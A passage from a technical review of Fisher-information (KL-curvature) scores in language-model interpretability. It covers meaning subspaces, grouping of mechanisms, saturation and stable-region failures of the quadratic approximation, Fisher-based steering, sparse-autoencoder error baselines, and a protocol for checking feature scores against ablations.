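Matena and Raffel also used the components to study how the model learns from examples in the prompt. The model classified 63.8 percent of film reviews correctly without examples and 91.6 percent with six. They then built a classifier from the components found without examples, assigning each component to a label if at least 75 percent of its top 16 reviews had that label. This classifier was correct on 88.7 percent of reviews. They take this as evidence that the prompt mostly changes how the model weights behaviours it already has. But the classifier may have used labels from thousands of reviews, so its accuracy doesn't establish that six examples work in this way.

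Applying the same factorization to G at many token positions would give directions in activation space to which the prediction is sensitive in particular groups of contexts. Like NPEFF's components, these directions would have no sign. They would also have no activations, so how much of each direction is present on a given input would still have to be measured.

### Comparing Fisher matrices across meanings

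If the aim is to find directions related to a particular distinction, comparing two averages of G may be enough. Tanvir and Zhong use this approach to separate changes of meaning from changes of wording. For each of 1,800 sentences, they have 10 paraphrases and 64 versions with a different meaning. For example, a doctor prescribing antibiotics becomes a nurse prescribing pain medication. Their method, Fisher-IRG, has three steps:

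1. Compute G at one layer for a set of paraphrases and average the results to get G_same. Do the same for versions with a different meaning to get G_diff.
2. Find the directions v for which vᵀG_diff v is largest relative to vᵀ(G_same + εI)v. The small term εI keeps the denominator above zero.
3. Keep the leading directions, typically 16, and test them on sentences left out of the first step.

The ratio compares how sensitive the predictions are in two sets of contexts. It does not directly compare the sentences' activations, so a direction can have a high ratio even if changing the meaning doesn't move the activation along it. Tanvir and Zhong acknowledge that the criterion alone doesn't show that the resulting subspace is stable under paraphrase, and they test its stability separately.

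They replaced the part of a sentence's activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part from another version of the sentence. Across seven language models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, the average KL divergence was 0.003 nats when the other version was a paraphrase and 3.79 nats when it had a different meaning. Replacing the part outside the subspace with that of a version with a different meaning gave 2.04 nats, so in this test the subspace's 16 directions had more effect on the prediction than the thousands of remaining directions combined.

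An earlier method, used for comparison, contrasts the covariances of the activation changes and ignores the output. The ratio between the effects of different-meaning and paraphrase replacements was about 1.2 to 1.4 times as large for the Fisher subspaces as for the earlier method's. The Fisher subspaces also changed slightly less when estimated from new samples, with distances between estimates 2 to 5 percent smaller. The two methods found almost unrelated directions. The average cosine between their subspaces was 0.06 to 0.07, compared with about 0.05 for two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space.

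The Fisher subspace was only slightly more accurate than the full activation in a retrieval test, where the task was to find a sentence's paraphrase among five versions with different meanings. Choosing the nearest activation gave the right answer 87.3 percent of the time with the full activation, 88.5 percent with the Fisher subspace, 80.3 percent with random subspaces of the same size, and 79.1 percent with the covariance method. The Fisher directions clearly retain information about meaning, but most of the evidence for their advantage comes from tests that measure effects on the prediction, and the method uses those same effects to choose the directions.

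### When similar effects come from different mechanisms

The metric can also group components already found. For example, two components with similar effects on the plausible tokens have a high Fisher cosine. William Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* tests whether such components belong to the same mechanism. The interpretability company Goodfire published this report, which has not been peer-reviewed. Its components come from parameter decomposition and are parts of a network's weights, not features of its activations.

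After parameter decomposition splits the weights into pieces, a further step groups the pieces into mechanisms. Mayner kept the pieces fixed and changed only the similarity measure used to group them. Before running the test, he named the Fisher cosine as the primary method and predicted that it would do better than coactivation, which measures the extent to which two pieces matter on the same inputs.

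The main test used 20 published decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms. The adjusted Rand index measures how well a grouping matches the known one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last column of the table gives the probability that two random pieces from the same mechanism have a higher similarity than two random pieces from different mechanisms.

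| Measure of similarity | Adjusted Rand index | Same-mechanism pair ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.992 | 99.7 percent |
| K-FAC | 0.248 | 94.2 percent |
| Shuffled control | −0.001 | 50.1 percent |
| Fisher cosine | −0.012 | 42.2 percent |

The Fisher cosine was at chance in all four families of networks. The 95 percent interval for its difference from coactivation was −1.016 to −0.985, so it clearly did worse than coactivation on these networks. K-FAC did better than the Fisher cosine, presumably because it also uses the layer's inputs and so reflects when a piece is in use. Its score varied greatly between families and reached 0.80 in one.

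Different mechanisms can have similar effects on the output. A model might predict "cup" by copying the word from an earlier sentence, or by retrieving the fact that people drink tea from cups. Components for these two processes would have a Fisher cosine near 1, although they respond to different inputs. A single mechanism can also contain components with unrelated effects. One that recognises recipes might raise the probability of "cup" through one component and lower the probability of legal terms through another, giving a cosine near zero.

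The published networks probably favour coactivation because their known mechanisms group pieces by the input feature they process, sometimes across several layers. Pieces that process the same feature should matter on the same inputs, whatever they do to the output. The test is therefore strong evidence against using output effects to recover mechanisms defined this way, but it doesn't show that coactivation would work as well for other definitions.

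On another benchmark of 27 decompositions with planted groups, the Fisher cosine scored 0.361 and K-FAC 0.314, while coactivation was at chance. Mayner doesn't count this as beating a working alternative, because coactivation carried no usable information about the groups in these cases. He also constructed cases where components had the same effect on the output but independent triggers, and in these coactivation scored 0.484 higher than the Fisher cosine. Over all the constructed cases, the Fisher cosine averaged 0.161 higher than coactivation, but the interval from −0.026 to 0.336 includes zero.

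The last test used a language model with 67 million parameters. The original plan required training and test text from separate documents, but the dataset didn't identify its documents, so Mayner split 977 sequences instead. He also asked a new question, whether masking parts of the model would do less damage if the parts were grouped by K-FAC or another gradient measure rather than by coactivation. The Fisher cosine was only a control.

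With 1,024 groups, he measured the area under the curve of KL divergence as more of the model was masked. A smaller area means less damage. The area was 0.0109 larger for K-FAC than for coactivation, and 0.0113 larger for the Fisher cosine. These differences are large because the average area on the validation text was 0.0080 for the three main methods. A control that ignored the direction of the output effects had an area 0.0070 larger than coactivation's, which was still better than the Fisher cosine.

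He also tested K-FAC and the other gradient measure, but not the Fisher cosine, on closing brackets and possessive pronouns. Removing the groups these two measures selected for a behaviour lowered the log probability of the right token by 7 to 8 nats less than removing the coactivation groups did. Removing the gradient-based groups also disturbed unrelated predictions less, partly because those groups contained less of what the model needed for the behaviour.

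The average pair term may be a better similarity measure than the Fisher cosine for finding mechanisms among features, because it also depends on whether two features are active together. But it would still separate parts of the same mechanism if they affect different tokens.

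## Checking the scores against real interventions

Every score so far uses the curvature of the KL divergence at the unchanged activation. Removing a feature moves the activation a finite distance from that point, and both the softmax Fisher matrix F and the Jacobian J can change along the way. F changes as the output probabilities shift, and J changes if the later layers respond differently to a large change than to a small one.

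### Large changes in the softmax

The first error is easiest to calculate if the logits respond linearly. Let u be the whole change in the logits, and suppose we apply a fraction s of it. The second derivative of the divergence with respect to s is the variance of u over tokens drawn from p_s, the distribution at that point. The divergence and its slope are both zero at the start, so integrating twice gives

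KL(p, p') = ∫₀¹ (1 − s) Var_{p_s}(u) ds

The quadratic formula uses the variance at s = 0 along the whole path, so it gives too large a value if the variance falls along the way and too small a value if it rises.

Both can happen. The table compares two cases. The first applies a logit change of (3, −3, 0) in the three-token example. The second removes a feature that adds 7 to the logit of "cup" in a context where the probabilities are 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001.

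| Share of the change applied | (3, −3, 0): predicted KL | Exact KL | Removing 7 from "cup": predicted KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.00049 | 0.00063 |
| 50 percent | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| 100 percent | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.049 | 1.15 |

In the first case, "cup" ends up with 99 percent of the probability. By then, further changes have little effect and the variance has fallen from 8.0 to 0.16, so the prediction is twice the exact value.

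In the second case, the prediction is too small by a factor of 23. The model is almost certain of "cup", so removing a little of the feature has almost no effect. The variance starts at 0.098 and peaks at 12.25 when 89 percent of the feature is gone. With the whole feature removed, the probability of "cup" falls to 0.31. The feature looks unimportant because it has already made the model almost certain, an effect called saturation.

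Saturation can also reverse the ranking of two features at a single position. Suppose another feature in the same context adds 12 to the logit of "glass", which has a probability of 0.001. The formula predicts 0.072 nats for removing it, more than the 0.049 for the "cup" feature. The exact value is 0.011 nats, about a hundredth of the "cup" feature's 1.15, because removing the feature can lower the probability of "glass" by at most 0.001.

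The difference R between the largest and smallest logit changes in the vocabulary limits the softmax error. The exact divergence lies between 2(e^(−R) − 1 + R)/R² and 2(e^R − 1 − R)/R² times the prediction. These factors are 0.85 and 1.19 for R = 0.5, and 0.74 and 1.44 for R = 1. For R = 7 they are 0.24 and 44, so the bounds are of little use for strong features. The bounds are also wider than necessary if the extreme changes fall on tokens with almost no probability.

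As with pairs of features, putting the full linear change, −a_i J d_i, into the exact formula for the divergence corrects the softmax error.

One should also choose a direction for the divergence before comparing numbers. The two directions agree for small changes, but in the saturated example the divergence is 1.15 nats from the original prediction to the changed one and 3.65 nats in the reverse direction.

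### Flat regions around activations

The corrected formula still assumes that the Jacobian stays constant. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found changes for which this assumption fails badly. They took the activations A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer, at the last token position. They ran the first prompt with its activation replaced by A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final hidden state moved.

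For prompts with different continuations, such as two versions of a sentence about a house that end in "was very" and "was in", the output hardly changed at first, then changed sharply over a short range of α, then hardly changed again until α reached 1. For similar prompts, such as two that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activations lie in stable regions, where small changes to them hardly affect the model's output, and that sharp boundaries separate these regions.

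They repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while models with random weights had nearly straight curves. The pattern also appeared in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

The metric can miss almost all of a feature's effect when removing the feature crosses a boundary. Suppose the later layers turn a feature's activation x into the logit change (1, −1, 0) multiplied by 1/(1 + exp(−20(x − 0.5))), a smooth step from 0 to 1. At x = 1 the slope is about 0.0009, so in the three-token example the formula predicts a divergence of less than a millionth of a nat for removing the feature. The actual divergence is 0.42 nats. A test with steps of 1 percent would not reveal the error, because both the predicted and the measured changes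 would be tiny.

It is unclear how often this happens for single features, because moving from one prompt's activation to another's is usually a much larger change than removing one feature. Janiak and colleagues also divided each curve by its value at α = 1, which reflects the full difference between two unrelated prompts, so a stretch that looks flat may still contain changes as large as a typical feature's effect. The jumps were smoother when they changed the activation after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, which suggests that the problem is worst in early layers.

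### Removing single features from Pythia-410M

Picozzi tested the score on features from a sparse autoencoder that reads layer 12 of Pythia-410M and keeps 32 active features per token. His earlier check of the formula used only very small steps, but here he removed whole features, setting one active feature to zero at a time in 303 cases covering 57 features. He compared the resulting KL divergence with ½ δhᵀGδh.

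The rank correlation between predicted and measured divergence was 0.997, compared with 0.896 for activation size alone. This result is the most relevant one for ranking features, because the test used the same score, kind of feature and intervention. It suggests that removing one of 32 features in a middle layer rarely saturates the softmax or crosses a boundary badly enough to change the ranking.

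Like the correlations from Pythia-1B, this one doesn't test whether the predictions are the right size. It also pools 303 cases from 18 groups of contexts, so some of the agreement may come from telling sensitive contexts apart from insensitive ones, but a researcher explaining a particular prediction needs to rank features within one context. Even if the scores were wrong for a handful of saturated features, the correlation across all 303 cases might fall only slightly.

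In the same experiment, Picozzi chose a set of tokens for each feature using separate texts, then removed the feature and measured the share of the total change in probability that fell on those tokens. The square of the feature's linear effect on the chosen tokens, divided by its Fisher score, had a rank correlation of 0.935 with this share. Attribution patching, which multiplies activation by gradient, reached 0.506. But attribution patching better predicted the absolute size of the effect, so the Fisher score helps mainly with judging how selective a feature is.

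### Steering as a test of direction

Steering can test whether the metric G ranks directions correctly, even when the steps are too large for its predicted divergences to be accurate. Suppose we steer towards some target, such as a higher probability for one word, and let q be the gradient of that target with respect to the activation. Many steps δh have the same first-order effect qᵀδh on the target, and the one along G⁻¹q has the smallest predicted divergence. A method that ignores the metric would step along q instead. If G describes the network well, the step along G⁻¹q should disturb other predictions less than a step along q with the same first-order effect.

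*FishBack* first measured how far G is from the Euclidean metric. The effective ranks given earlier for GPT-2 Small are 2.4 percent of the residual stream's width at layer 3 and 17.1 percent at layer 11. The closest multiple of the identity matrix differed from G by a median of more than 97 percent of G's size across contexts. Most of a random step's length therefore lies in directions that hardly affect the prediction.

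The steering task was to change the form of the next verb, for example from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". Each method raised the probability of the new form, relative to the old one, to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The off-target KL divergence measures how much the distribution over all other tokens changed, and the methods are compared at equal success on the target. The Euclidean version used the same procedure without the correction from G. The table shows its off-target divergence divided by the Fisher version's.

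| Model | Layers | Median ratio | Middle half of cases | Fisher version lower | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3, 6, 9, 11 | 1.30 | 1.03 to 1.82 | 80.1 percent | 366 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8, 16 | 1.79 | 0.90 to 5.13 | 70.3 percent | 236 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6, 18 | 2.45 | 1.38 to 4.84 | 86.7 percent | 165 |

The metric clearly helps, though the Euclidean step was better in 13 to 30 percent of cases. The Qwen ratio deserves some caution because it covers only cases where both versions succeeded, and on that model the Euclidean version reached only 23 to 36 percent of its targets, compared with 68 to 75 percent for the Fisher version.

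The table also leaves out the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, layer 24 of Llama and layer 27 of Qwen, where the advantage over the Euclidean version was no longer significant. Including comparisons with other steering methods, only 1 of 18 comparisons was significant at that layer in Llama and 2 of 18 in Qwen, compared with 15 of 17 and 15 of 18 at the earliest layers tested.

*FishBack* attributes this to a flatter metric, in which the largest and smallest retained eigenvalues differ less, so a correction helps less. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Llama the ratio between these eigenvalues was practically the same at layers 16 and 24 (about 4,000 and 3,900), but the number of significant comparisons fell from 10 of 18 to 1 of 18. In GPT-2 Small, the advantage lasted through the deepest layer tested.

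*FishBack* also steered with the Fisher matrix of the final hidden state, applied at the earlier layer without carrying it back through the Jacobian J. This was no better than Euclidean steering on the two larger models, and it was worse at three of the four layers on GPT-2 Small. So the gain depends on carrying the matrix back through the Jacobian, not only on giving more weight to likely tokens.

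Picozzi also predicted the size of the advantage before steering. For 11 models, three steering targets and three depths, he used G to calculate how much more a Euclidean step should disturb other predictions than a Fisher step with the same effect on the target. Over 3,515 measurements, the median ratio of measured to predicted advantage was 0.967. The agreement weakened as the steps grew, as expected for a prediction based on local curvature. For three step sizes spanning a factor of ten, the average ratios were 0.918, 0.860 and 0.755, and the ratio fell as the step size increased in every model.

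Picozzi's advantages were much larger than those in *FishBack*. Euclidean steps disturbed other predictions 11.8 times as much as Fisher steps on average at a quarter of the model's depth, and 6.6 times as much at three quarters. Step size can't fully explain the gap between the two projects. When Picozzi edited 30 facts in GPT-2 by shifting the log-odds of the new answer by 5, a large change, the Euclidean edits still disturbed other tokens 10.6 times as much. The projects also differ in their targets, their measures of off-target changes and their constraints on the Fisher step. The metric should give an advantage, but the size of that advantage depends heavily on the task.

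A good steering direction is also limited evidence that individual scores are accurate, because the best direction would stay the same even if the formula overestimated every divergence threefold. *FishBack* uses a worst-case bound to find a distance within which the formula is guaranteed to be accurate. It reports that in a small synthetic model, the Fisher direction stayed almost parallel to the exact optimum for steps 82 to 1,183 times longer than that distance. Because the bound is worst-case, the formula may also have been reasonably accurate well beyond it.

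### Autoencoder errors and the choice of baseline

Comparisons with random directions are informative only if the random directions are a fair match, as a puzzling result from 2024 shows. In GPT-2 small, replacing an activation with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction changed the model's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as moving it the same distance in a random direction. The autoencoders' errors seemed to lie in unusually harmful directions.

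Daniel Lee (2024) found that most of the gap came from the baseline. The squared Fisher norm of a random vector with no preferred direction is, on average, its squared length times tr(G)/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. This average is small when G is large in only a few percent of directions. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an autoencoder's errors lie mostly in the directions with more variation. If the model's predictions also depend mainly on those directions, even an ordinary reconstruction error will look harmful compared with a random vector.

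An earlier attempt to fix this moved the activation towards a random one with realistic statistics. But that also removes part of the original activation, including part of every active feature, and this removal has a large effect of its own. Lee instead drew two random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations and used the difference between them as the direction. At layer 6, over about 2 million tokens, steps in these directions changed the predictions about as much as autoencoder errors of the same length. At other layers, the errors sometimes had more effect than these steps and sometimes less.

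The workshop version, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, concludes that the errors are "no longer pathologically high". That seems right in general, and the original anomaly is now mainly of historical interest. But the differences between layers remain unexplained, and an error no worse than a matched random one can still damage the predictions.

Lee also tested steps of up to about 100 in length along each direction. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations was about 82. For autoencoders trained to keep the output unchanged, steps along the reconstruction error had little effect up to a length of about 50, then the divergence rose steeply. A score computed at the original activation would describe only the effect of small steps.

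Features from autoencoders trained purely on the output also had less effect per unit length than features from ordinary ones. Lee suggests this is because such autoencoders exploit unusual regions of activation space. The comparison involved adding features that were inactive in the text, so it doesn't show what removing an active feature would do. It also matched the autoencoders by number of active features, although those trained on the output preserve more of the model's performance at the same number.

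### A protocol for checking scores

These results suggest checking scores on a sample before relying on them for a whole dictionary. A few hundred combinations of a feature and a token position are enough for a first check:

1. Sample from the whole range of scores, including very low ones. Any important feature that the metric has missed will have a low score, so testing only the top of the ranking can't find it.
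2. Remove 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of each feature's contribution. At each step, record the quadratic prediction, the exact softmax formula applied to the linear logit changes, and the measured KL divergence.
3. Compare the ranking by score with the ranking by full ablation, both within each position and over all positions together. Rank the same features by activation size and by gradient times activation as well.
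4. Replace the removed vector a_i d_i with random vectors of the same length. Use one set with no preferred direction and another with the covariance of real activations.
5. Repeat the comparison on documents that played no part in choosing the features or settings, including documents of a different kind. Compute uncertainty by resampling whole documents, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent.
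6. Report the results separately by the probability of the most likely token, for example below 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.9, from 0.9 to 0.99, and above 0.99.

For 300 combinations, the removals and two random controls each take about 2,100 partial forward passes. Adding the small amounts as well as removing them, then averaging the two divergences, makes the second step more precise because the third-order error has opposite signs in the two directions. In the saturated example, removing a tenth of the feature gives 0.00063 nats and adding a tenth gives 0.00039, for an average of 0.00051, close to the predicted 0.00049.

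The ablations should use the same reference value as the score, whether zero or an average. Ablating one feature at a time can't reveal redundancy, so the joint ablations described earlier are needed for that. The loss measurements described earlier are also needed, because the KL divergence doesn't show whether a feature helps or harms the predictions.

The table lists what different failures usually mean.

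| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The prediction is wrong even for the smallest steps | An error in the code, or rounding |
| Large steps fail, but the exact softmax formula corrects them | Changing probabilities, including saturation |
| Large steps fail with both formulas, and the error grows smoothly | Later layers that respond nonlinearly or compensate |
| The measured divergence jumps between two step sizes | A boundary between stable regions |
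| Ranks agree over all positions but not within them | The score mostly separates sensitive positions from insensitive ones |
| Activation size ranks the features equally well | The metric adds little for these features and this text |
| Covariance-matched random vectors have as much effect as the feature | The feature's effect reflects its length and the directions in which activations vary |
| Ranks differ between two samples of similar text | Too few positions where the features are active |
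| Ranks are stable within one kind of text but not across kinds | Importance that depends on the subject or style |
| Only confident predictions fail, with too small a predicted effect | Saturation |

If saturation is the problem, one can avoid ablating the whole dictionary by first comparing each feature's linear effect on the gap between the two highest logits with the size of that gap. In the saturated example, the gap is 6.9 and the feature contributes 7, so removing the feature would eliminate the model's preference for "cup". Any feature that contributes more than about half of the gap is worth ablating.

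This test can't find features that keep an activation on one side of a boundary, because their linear effects on the logits are also close to zero. The best candidates for such features are strongly active ones with low scores, particularly in early layers, and finding out whether they matter requires ablating them.
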